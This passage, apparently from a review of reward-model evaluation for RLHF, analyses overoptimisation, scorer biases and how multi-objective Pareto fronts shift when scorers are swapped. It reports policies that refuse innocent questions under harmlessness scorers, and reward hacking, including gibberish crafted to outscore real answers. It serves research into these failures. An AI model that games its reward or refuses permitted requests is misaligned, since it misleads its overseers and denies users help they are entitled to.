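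In another test, people judged language models trained on reward models' choices. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, researchers took 8,000 prompts with 16 responses each, used nine reward models to choose among the responses, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after training. However, the test covered only nine reward models, and correlations are less stable within a narrow range at the top.

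A highly ranked reward model can also improve a policy on one test and worsen it on another. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used two well-ranked reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both raised its score on InFoBench, an open-ended test of following instructions, from 78.1% to 82.0% and 83.5%. But both lowered its score on the strictest measure of IFEval, which checks precise requirements such as format, from 72.5% to 68.0% and 70.2%. Gehrmann cites evidence that a reward model's weakest results predict the quality of the trained policy better than its average does.

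For a researcher who has to choose a public scorer, the most practical check may be to collect human ratings for the responses at hand. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show how to turn such ratings into a forecast. They model optimisation as a gradual shift of weight towards high-scoring responses, and measure its strength, d, by the KL divergence between the new mix of responses and the old one (zero means no change). For small shifts, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

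A√d + Bd.

A depends on the overall correlation between the scores and the human ratings. B depends on how that relationship changes as more weight goes to higher scores. Suppose two scorers both have a correlation of 0.5 with ratings whose standard deviation is 1, so that A is 0.71 for each. At d = 0.1, the gain is 0.27 for a scorer with B = 0.5 and 0.17 for one with B = −0.5, a difference that the correlation alone would not show.

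Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items in several collections of summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gains on the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. The method needs at least two human ratings per item, and an example in the paper uses 300 items, which most academic groups could manage. It covers only very gentle optimisation. The tests stopped at d = 0.1, and even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19 by the standard formula. When the researchers trained a policy with DPO, the actual gain was about half what the idealised model predicted for the same distance.

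## How optimisation exploits a fixed scorer

Most alignment methods optimise much harder than Choi and colleagues' forecasts allow for. A scorer that ranks ordinary text well can then fail, because the method searches for high-scoring text, which includes text the scorer overrates as well as good text.

### What 73.7% accuracy buys

The GPT-2 harmless model ranks 73.7% of its test pairs correctly. If its score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, Wen and colleagues' formula implies a correlation of about 0.68 between score and quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses (best-of-16) would then raise the score by 1.77 standard deviations on average, but true quality by only about 1.2 of its own standard deviations (0.68 × 1.77).

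The calculation assumes that the test labels are correct. If 15% of them are wrong, quality rises by about 1.5 standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that 16 responses to one prompt differ in quality as much as the test pairs do. If they differ less, more of the choices are due to scoring error and the gain is smaller.

In this model, harder selection never lowers quality. With 1,000 responses, the score rises by 3.2 standard deviations and quality by 2.2. Independent, normally distributed errors can therefore explain why reported gains are too large, but not why quality would start to fall.

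### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are uncommon when a scorer's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, but they occur far more often than under a normal distribution, and a method that searches for high scores will find them.

Suppose that half of all responses are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. If a response scores 5, the scorer overrated it by 4 if it is good and by 5 if it is bad. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the response is almost certainly good. With a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, an error of 4 is only about twice as likely. The table shows the chance that a response is good at each of three scores, under these two distributions and the Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than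 the normal's but lighter than the t-distribution's.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

With heavy tails, an extreme score eventually stops being related to quality, and the chance falls back to 50%, the same as for a randomly chosen response. The true gain from selection disappears while the score keeps rising.

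Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n follows the same three patterns whenever quality has an upper limit and the scorer's errors don't depend on quality. In their simulations with up to 512 responses, strongly heavy-tailed errors always made quality fall. A higher correlation between score and quality changed where the fall came but did not prevent it. They also found that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random even with normally distributed errors, if the errors vary most among bad responses, because the highest scores then go mainly to those responses. One simulated scorer that failed in this way had a pairwise accuracy of 0.828, well above that of the GPT-2 models.

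Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether two public scorers, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling-7B, have heavy-tailed errors. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it. Their guarantee of good results with light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't.

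Gui and colleagues tested 13 public reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on Python programming tasks. There, choosing the best of 32 with Starling-7B gave 16.5 percentage points fewer correct programs than choosing at random, and even with a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model the drop was 7.6 points. Severe failure was therefore uncommon with moderate selection. However, the results don't cover selection from larger pools, such as 1,000 responses, and failures in helpfulness can't be checked this way because there is no answer key.

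*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving even with heavy tails if correct responses produce more of the extreme scores than incorrect ones do.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Researchers need a measure of quality that they can apply thousands of times to track how quality falls during optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model, called the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, and the researchers trained smaller scorers, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each scorer and treated the gold model's score as the true measure of quality.

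They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of the log ratio in the usual reinforcement learning penalty. For best-of-n there is a formula. A response that outscores a share u of the policy's responses becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely to appear, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

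This is exact when responses never tie, and an upper bound otherwise. It comes to 1.8 for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000, in units called nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes, and both differ between scorers and between the two methods. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which is about best-of-150, with a gain of 1. By d = 4 the gain would be gone. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

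With larger scorers, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. For best-of-n, α and β changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the scorer's size, while for reinforcement learning, size mainly affected β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. The policy's size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

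Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise can't produce a falling curve. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the scorer's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

Two features of the design probably made the problem look milder than it is with a downloaded scorer. The scorers learned from the policy's own responses, whereas the GPT-2 pair learned from those of older Anthropic models. The scorers also shared an architecture with the gold model. And because the gold model was itself a reward model standing in for human judgement, the experiment couldn't detect where the two differed.

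### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the design with newer models. They trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each scorer, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true gain.

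That peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers flipped a third of the labels to add noise. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest scorers almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

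Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit for a simplified case in which quality is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, further optimisation can't raise the limit, because the preference data don't contain enough information about which responses are best.

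The finding about policy size rested on only two sizes and has held up less well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts it with later work on DPO and similar methods, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That work also found that performance rose and then fell with DPO too, so avoiding a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

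### Features that raise the score

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a scorer's biases. If the scorer overrates long answers, the policy can learn to raise its score on every prompt by writing more. It can't learn to exploit random errors, because they differ from one response to the next.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured length bias by splitting RewardBench's pairs according to which response was longer. FsfairX, a scorer built on Llama 3 8B, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter scorer, had almost no gap (89.9% and 89.3%), so small scorers don't always have this bias.

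A simple length penalty subtracts a small amount from the score for each character. For FsfairX, it raised accuracy to 85.1% on pairs where the correct answer was shorter and lowered it to 93.5% on the others. It did more damage when applied to GRM. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label training data for a Llama policy, the penalty cut the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 40.2%, but raised it from 37.5% to 44.5% on the length-adjusted version of the benchmark. Which win rate is the better measure depends on how much of people's preference for longer answers is mistaken.

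Formatting has a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares responses that contain a feature such as bold text with copies that have it removed. An unbiased scorer should rate the formatted version higher about half the time. The table gives results for four public models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 8B, with 200 pairs per feature.

| Scorer | Bold text rated higher | List rated higher | Emoji rated higher |
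|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, yet its preference for lists grew. People also tend to choose answers with bold text and lists, so some of this preference may be legitimate, but a win rate near 100% goes far beyond a mild preference. Very little data can create such a bias. When Zhang and colleagues added training pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, the scorer's win rate for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with biased scorers then used the favoured formatting more often.

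Scorers trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF have a comparable weakness for refusals, even when the question is innocent.

Rewording can change a score without changing the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces, and tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the right solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. Among the seven models that return a score directly, the most accurate one lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes were deliberately misleading, so the results overstate how often ordinary text would cause trouble. But best-of-n compares many phrasings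 of similar answers, so if the scorer is sensitive to wording, it will often select for phrasing instead of content.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, by having them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer, and common tokens scored higher than they should have. Three of the ten models came from Ray2333, who also uploaded the GPT-2 pair. The smallest of the three, built on Gemma 2 2B, gave "love" 4.3 and "pathologist" −9.3, about the same score as "killers". Several models also gave very low scores to words for Black people, Jewish people and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may have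 caused this, since the training data often mention these groups in hostile text. One-word answers with almost no context are an unusual test, but a policy trained on such a scorer could learn to avoid mentioning these groups. Perspective's false alarms would encourage the same avoidance.

The most extreme failures involve meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find gibberish that scored highly on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 points, while two kinds of gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. One kind outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer 97.6% of the time, and the other did so every time. Large scorers can be vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found low-quality text that earned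 high scores from the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Both teams searched deliberately for these failures, whereas an ordinary policy starts from readable text and would have to move a long way to reach them.

### Which methods move furthest

Best-of-n changes the output distribution the least, because it chooses among responses that the policy already writes. It can make any response at most n times as likely. With n = 16, a response that the policy would write once in a million attempts appears at most 16 times in a million.

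Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The policy can therefore end up routinely writing text that the starting model would almost never write.

Reward-guided decoding can also move the output distribution far from the base model's, depending on how strongly it weights the reward. The divergence adds up over the response, so an average of 0.1 nats per token comes to about 13 nats over 128 tokens, more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces. Many of these methods also use the scorer to rate unfinished text, which it was not trained on. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking (higher rewards with worse text) in methods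 that leave the weights unchanged.

Rewards-in-Context instead conditions the policy on target scores written into the prompt. If the policy exactly reproduced the top 10% of its training text by score, it would diverge by 2.3 nats from the training text as a whole, or by 4.6 nats for the top 1%. The training text also starts out as HH-RLHF, the dataset used to train the GPT-2 scorers. Conditioning therefore probably stays closest to text like the scorers' training data, at least until users request scores higher than any in the data or the policy begins training on its own high-scoring responses. It doesn't remove the statistical problem, though. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a scorer's errors have heavy enough tails, selecting text above an ever higher score eventually gives no gain in quality.

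This ordering is an inference from different experiments. KL divergence measures distance from the starting policy, which may itself write quite differently from the scorer's training text, and a greater distance doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce either the gain or the fall in gold score. When they compared the two methods at equal training scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

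### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

Researchers have known about overoptimisation for years, and a reasonable objection is that standard precautions already deal with it. A KL penalty does discourage the most absurd text. When Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that Starling-7B scored too highly, the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence for an average gain of less than 0.03 points.

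The KL penalty is less useful against biases in plausible text, such as slightly longer answers, because a policy can adopt them while staying close to the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail completely, because a policy that very rarely produces a response with an enormous score can have a high average reward and almost no KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. Capping the reward prevents this. Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that limiting rewards to a range from 0 to B keeps the KL divergence within a multiple of B/β, and in their tests a cap reduced reward hacking during decoding.

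Early stopping requires knowing where quality peaks, which the training score can't show because it keeps rising. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts, with known correct answers, to choose a limit on n for each scorer and task, then tested the limits on the other half. Compared with always using 32 responses, this gained 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations and 0.9 points across all 65. Softening the selection, so that the top-scoring response isn't always chosen, did about as well. Both figures depend on having a way to check answers. For helpfulness or harmlessness, that would mean human ratings or at least a good held-out scorer.

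Ensembles average several scorers so that their errors partly cancel. In the normal example above, five scorers with independent errors would raise the true gain from best-of-16 from 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations. If the scorers share half of their error variance, the gain is only 1.35, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 1.4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging shrinks independent errors with the square root of the number of scorers but does not remove a shared bias.

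*Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles of scorers reduced reward hacking but had no effect on several real examples. Some of the scorers differed from pretraining onwards, and others only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with extended training, accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell while the group's reward rose. An ensemble of public scorers trained on HH-RLHF would probably do worse than these, because its members would all have learned from the same labels.

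Improving the scorer itself also helps. Wu and colleagues trained one to give paraphrases similar scores. This cut its average accuracy loss on altered chat pairs from 15.3 to 7.9 points, though its accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Responses chosen with this scorer beat those chosen with a standard one in up to 59% of comparisons, according to a Llama judge. Bukharin and colleagues added the bad text they found to the scorer's training data, which made later reinforcement learning more stable.

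Another option is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the scorer between rounds. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final gain, if α and β stay the same throughout. But in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its scorer can adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. Retraining would also give each research group a different scorer, and papers adopted the public ones largely because they stay the same.

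## What happens to Pareto fronts when the scorers are swapped

A published Pareto front is made up of average scores, so a biased scorer can push the whole curve outwards, change its shape or make the wrong method look best. Readers can't detect this from the plot. The most direct test is to rescore the same responses with different scorers.

### How researchers draw a front

Lee and colleagues draw MAESTRO's harmless–helpful front by generating responses to the test prompts at eleven weightings, scoring every response with both scorers, and plotting the two average scores for each weighting.

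The number of weightings tested can affect a front's hypervolume, because an extra point can raise it but never lower it. Adding (2, 2) to the points (1, 3) and (3, 1), for example, raises the hypervolume from 5 to 6, measured from (0, 0), although the model is the same. Yang and colleagues tested MORLHF, which trains a separate policy with reinforcement learning for each weighting, at only five weightings because of the compute it requires, but they tested Rewarded soups and their own method across the full range in steps of 0.1.

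### The reference point can decide the winner

Suppose method A has the points (1, 3) and (3, 1), and method B has only (2, 2). From (0, 0), A's two rectangles have an area of 3 each and overlap by 1, so A beats B by 5 to 4. From (0.9, 0.9), B wins by 1.21 to 0.41. The higher reference point turns A's rectangles into strips 0.1 wide and 2.1 long, while B keeps a square with sides of 1.1. In general, from a reference point at (t, t),

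A covers (1 − t)(5 − t) and B covers (2 − t)²,

so the two methods tie at t = 0.5.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point for each goal at the lowest score minus a tenth of the range of scores. When only A and B are compared, the reference point is (0.8, 0.8), and B wins by 1.44 to 0.84. Adding a poor third method that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point to (−0.3, −0.3), and A then wins by 6.89 to 5.29, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed.

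Changing the reference point can change which of two fronts has the larger hypervolume only when neither encloses the other. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's harmless–helpful front lies outside all the others, so its lead in hypervolume doesn't depend on the reference point.

Hypervolume is also only one way to summarise a front. Lee and colleagues report three others, all based on a weighted score, which multiplies each goal's average by its weight and adds the results. The three measures are the average weighted score across all weightings, the lowest weighted score at any weighting, and the gap between the highest and lowest. The table gives their results for Reddit summaries, with a preference scorer on one axis and the faithfulness detector on the other. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded soups that trains its copies on mixed rewards before blending them. Panacea builds the weighting into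 part of the model's parameters.

| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Average weighted score (higher is better) | Worst-served weighting (higher is better) | Gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
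| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |

A different method scores best in each column, even though the scorer is the same. Panacea has the smallest hypervolume but the highest average weighted score, because it does very well on some weightings and badly on others. MAESTRO leads Bone Soups in hypervolume by 0.008, but its results have a standard deviation of 0.111 across training runs, so the two are effectively tied.

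The three weighted measures also depend on the scorers' units. Doubling every number from one scorer would make its goal count for twice as much in the weighted score. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the same change would double every method's hypervolume, so the ranking of methods by hypervolume would stay the same.

### How much of the trade-off comes from the scorers

Lee and colleagues report six agreement figures, including the 26% between the GPT-2 harmless and helpful models. The table also gives the rank correlation between each pair of scorers, and both measures were taken before any reinforcement learning.

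| Prompts | Scorers | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless and helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmless and helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | GPT-2 summary scorer and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | OpenAssistant DeBERTa and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

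These correlations largely determine the shape of a front. Suppose a system samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. If the scores for both goals are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, putting all the weight on one goal raises its score by 1.77 and changes the other by 1.77ρ. Equal weights raise both scores by 1.77 · √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Correlation between scorers | All weight on the first goal | Equal weights |
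|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | (1.77, −1.18) | (0.72, 0.72) |
| −0.19 | (1.77, −0.34) | (1.12, 1.12) |
| +0.67 | (1.77, 1.18) | (1.61, 1.61) |
| +1 | (1.77, 1.77) | (1.77, 1.77) |

The policy and its 16 responses could be identical in all four rows. The front is long when the correlation is −0.67, close to the value for the GPT-2 pair, and every gain on one goal brings a large loss on the other. At +0.67, the same responses produce a short front and almost no conflict between the goals.

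Some of the disagreement between the harmless and helpful scorers must be real, because a full answer to a dangerous question is both useful and unsafe. But the scorers agreed on 26.0% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 26.1% in BeaverTails, even though about three-quarters of HH-RLHF's test pairs come from its helpful part and BeaverTails consists mostly of harmful prompts. If dangerous prompts were the main cause, the scorers should disagree less on HH-RLHF. This suggests that much of the conflict comes from the scorers' biases, such as the harmless scorer favoring refusals and the helpful scorer favoring long answers. Tanwar and Atanasova found the same kind of split on innocent questions in models trained with a similar recipe.

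Bradley-Terry scores are meant to compare responses to the same prompt. If some of Lee and colleagues' pairs mixed responses to different prompts, differences between the prompts would also have affected the agreement.

The conflict between humour and helpfulness seems to come even more from how the two are defined. The humour scorer gives higher scores to brief replies, while the helpfulness instruction in MAESTRO's prompt specifies "a thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details", so a front between the two may mostly reflect reply length. Similarly, Rame and colleagues point out that in image captioning, a shorter, more precise caption can raise the BLEU score, which rewards words that match a human caption, but lower ROUGE, which rewards covering more of the human caption.

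Another experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this reading. They took a policy trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and scored the replies with the humour classifier. The policy still traced most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the model before reinforcement learning, given the same prompts. They conclude that the policy had learned to follow stated preferences in general. That may be right, but a policy that has learned to move between short refusals and long answers would also get varied humour scores from a classifier that scores short replies higher.

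Labels can create conflict between goals in the same way. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, the policy has a separate output layer for each goal, and users can choose one layer or mix several. With the full preference data, the helpfulness layer scored only 0.5 percentage points higher on helpfulness than the honesty layer. When the researchers used only pairs whose helpfulness and honesty labels disagreed, the difference grew to 1.5 points. An ordinary DPO policy, which has one output layer for both goals, fell from 60.4% to 34.0% on helpfulness and from 30.6% to 7.3% on honesty.

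At the other extreme, a paper can plot a front between two scorers that measure nearly the same thing. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced HoE, which combines small add-on modules specialised for different weightings. One of its seven two-goal tests pairs the GPT-2 summary scorer with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, both of which estimate which summary people would prefer. HoE beat Rewards-in-Context on this test by 2 points on one axis and 0.8 on the other. The test is a fair measure of optimisation, but it doesn't represent a choice that users have to make between two goals.

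### A front that shrank to a point

Lee and colleagues also trained MAESTRO on Reddit summaries with the DeBERTa model in place of the GPT-2 summary scorer, again paired with the faithfulness scorer. MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and the policy gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. MORLHF uses a separate policy for each weighting, but its front spread out only slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two scorers being nearly independent.

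Near-independence can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-2 summary scorer is about as close to independent of the faithfulness detector as DeBERTa is (43.6% agreement, against 43.8%), yet MAESTRO traced a front with it, although other weightings beat many of the points on that front. Independent scorers also leave plenty of room for trade-offs when optimisation is limited. In the best-of-16 example, a correlation of zero gives (1.77, 0) at one end, (0, 1.77) at the other and (1.25, 1.25) in the middle. The front shrinks only if a single response can score close to the maximum on both goals, and a correlation measured before training doesn't show whether such responses exist.

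The scorers' scales may have contributed. MAESTRO trains its policy on a weighted sum of raw scores. If one scorer's scores vary five times as much as the other's, equal weights act like weights of 83% and 17%, and most of the eleven weightings favour the same goal. Switching to a scorer with the same correlation but a larger spread could therefore change the front considerably.

### Lee and colleagues' evaluator swap

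The most informative swap is the one that revealed MAESTRO's yogurt refusals. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses on the harmless–helpful task for both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They scored harmlessness with Harmless-RewardModel, which Nicholas Kluge Corrêa published in 2023, and helpfulness with another held-out model.

MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular scorers rather than the goals behind them.

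On HH-RLHF, the swap also changed the shape of the fronts. For every method, the half with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both axes, because the harmlessness scores of refusals to innocent questions changed from positive to negative.

Swapping a scorer can move a policy off the front. Suppose policies trained with three different weightings score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) for harmlessness and helpfulness under the training scorers, so all three are on the front. A new harmlessness scorer penalizes needless refusals and lowers only the most cautious policy's score, from 3 to 1. That policy is now at (1, 1), which is worse than (2, 2) on both goals. Under the new scorer, it gave up helpfulness without gaining harmlessness, and a user who asked for maximum harmlessness would have done better with the balanced setting.

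Lee and colleagues say that the flaw in the training scorer affects every method equally. All the methods faced the same flawed reward, but a method that optimises harder should learn more of the needless refusals. The damage may therefore be unequal, even though the top methods kept their order.

They treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the right response. But their example from that dataset is "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" Hunting is legal in many places, and at equal weights MAESTRO gave a sensible list with a reminder to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. A scorer that always rewards refusals looks accurate on a dataset where refusing is nearly always right, so using BeaverTails mostly makes the flaw harder to detect.

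The swap has other limits. Lee and colleagues were testing their own method, and the replacement scorers are also public models with their own errors. The swap covered only the harmless–helpful pair, so nobody has checked the humour and summary fronts this way. The paper plots the results without giving hypervolumes, so readers can see that MAESTRO stayed ahead but can't tell how much of its lead survived.

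### Did the new scorers sink Rewards-in-Context?

On BeaverTails, Rewards-in-Context was already behind before the scorers were swapped. Its harmless–helpful hypervolume under the training scorers was 6.60, the lowest of the five methods with a reported figure. Panacea, the next lowest, had 7.72. These figures come from Lee and colleagues, but they don't fit their description of the method as training well under the original scorers and then collapsing under the new ones. Rewards-in-Context stayed behind after the swap, and the new scorers may have widened the gap.

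Yang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024. On HH-RLHF, with the same two GPT-2 scorers, Rewards-in-Context had a better front than both Rewarded soups and MORLHF. Something other than the scorers must therefore have changed the ranking. The table compares Rewards-in-Context with Rewarded soups across three papers. In every row, the methods are graded by the same kind of scorer they train on, with no held-out check.

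| Paper and task | Measure | Rewards-in-Context | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, HH-RLHF, harmless–helpful | Plotted front | Ahead | Behind |
| Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume | 6.60 | 8.79 |
| Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails, humour–helpful | Hypervolume | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Hypervolume | 1.32 | 0.92 |
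| Li and colleagues, HelpSteer, five goals with equal weights | Average score | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Li and colleagues, two datasets not used in training | Settings won, out of 14 | 4 | 10 |

Rewards-in-Context wins about half of these comparisons, and the results depend on the task. It leads on summaries in both Yang and colleagues' paper and Lee and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Base Llama 2 scored well on faithfulness, but ordinary supervised training on summaries raised its preference scores and lowered its faithfulness. Rewarded soups and MORLHF started from the trained model, while Rewards-in-Context started from the base model. Its lead on summaries could therefore come as much from the starting point as from the method.

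The amount of training data also changed. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training examples and Lee and colleagues' version of BeaverTails has 30,000, but Lee and colleagues kept the 20,000 supervised steps for Rewards-in-Context. If they also kept Yang and colleagues' batch size of eight, the policy made more than five passes through BeaverTails, compared with about one through HH-RLHF, and had far more opportunity to memorise its examples.

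The relative GPU time of the two methods also changed, another sign that the comparisons weren't alike. In 2024, Rewards-in-Context needed about a quarter of the GPU time that Rewarded soups did. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it needed slightly more than Rewarded soups, 20.1 hours against 18.5.

Tuning can move a front by a similar amount. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups' front collapsed when its main setting was 0.6, the value the original paper recommends, so they used 0.7. They also left out one step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. For MAESTRO, they compared three fixed ways of choosing which weightings to train on. Concentrating on balanced weightings worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

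There is still good reason to think that Rewards-in-Context depends unusually heavily on its scorers. It prompts the policy to reach particular scores, including extreme ones. Yang and colleagues rescale each scorer's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the highest target, about 4, is about four standard deviations above the mean. With two goals, any goal with at least half the weight gets the highest target, and the other goal's target falls linearly with its weight. Weights of 70% and 30% give targets of about 4 and 0.8.

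Equal weights set a target of 4 on both goals. If the training data had the same negative correlation that Lee and colleagues measured, and the scores were normally distributed, the sum of those two targets would be nearly ten standard deviations above average, so the training data would contain no similar responses. Yang and colleagues' later training rounds add better examples, but the policy must still extrapolate from patterns in the scores, and a different scorer's scores may not follow those patterns.

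Conditioning on scores should keep a policy closer to ordinary text than reinforcement learning does, so the distances discussed in the previous section suggested that it would hold up better under new scorers. Instead, the methods that use reinforcement learning held up better. Either distance from the starting model is a poor guide to how well gains carry over to another scorer, or Rewards-in-Context was already behind before the swap because its training was weak. Lee and colleagues could separate these explanations by choosing versions of each method with equal hypervolume under the training scorers and then scoring them with the held-out ones.

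### What changed in other swaps

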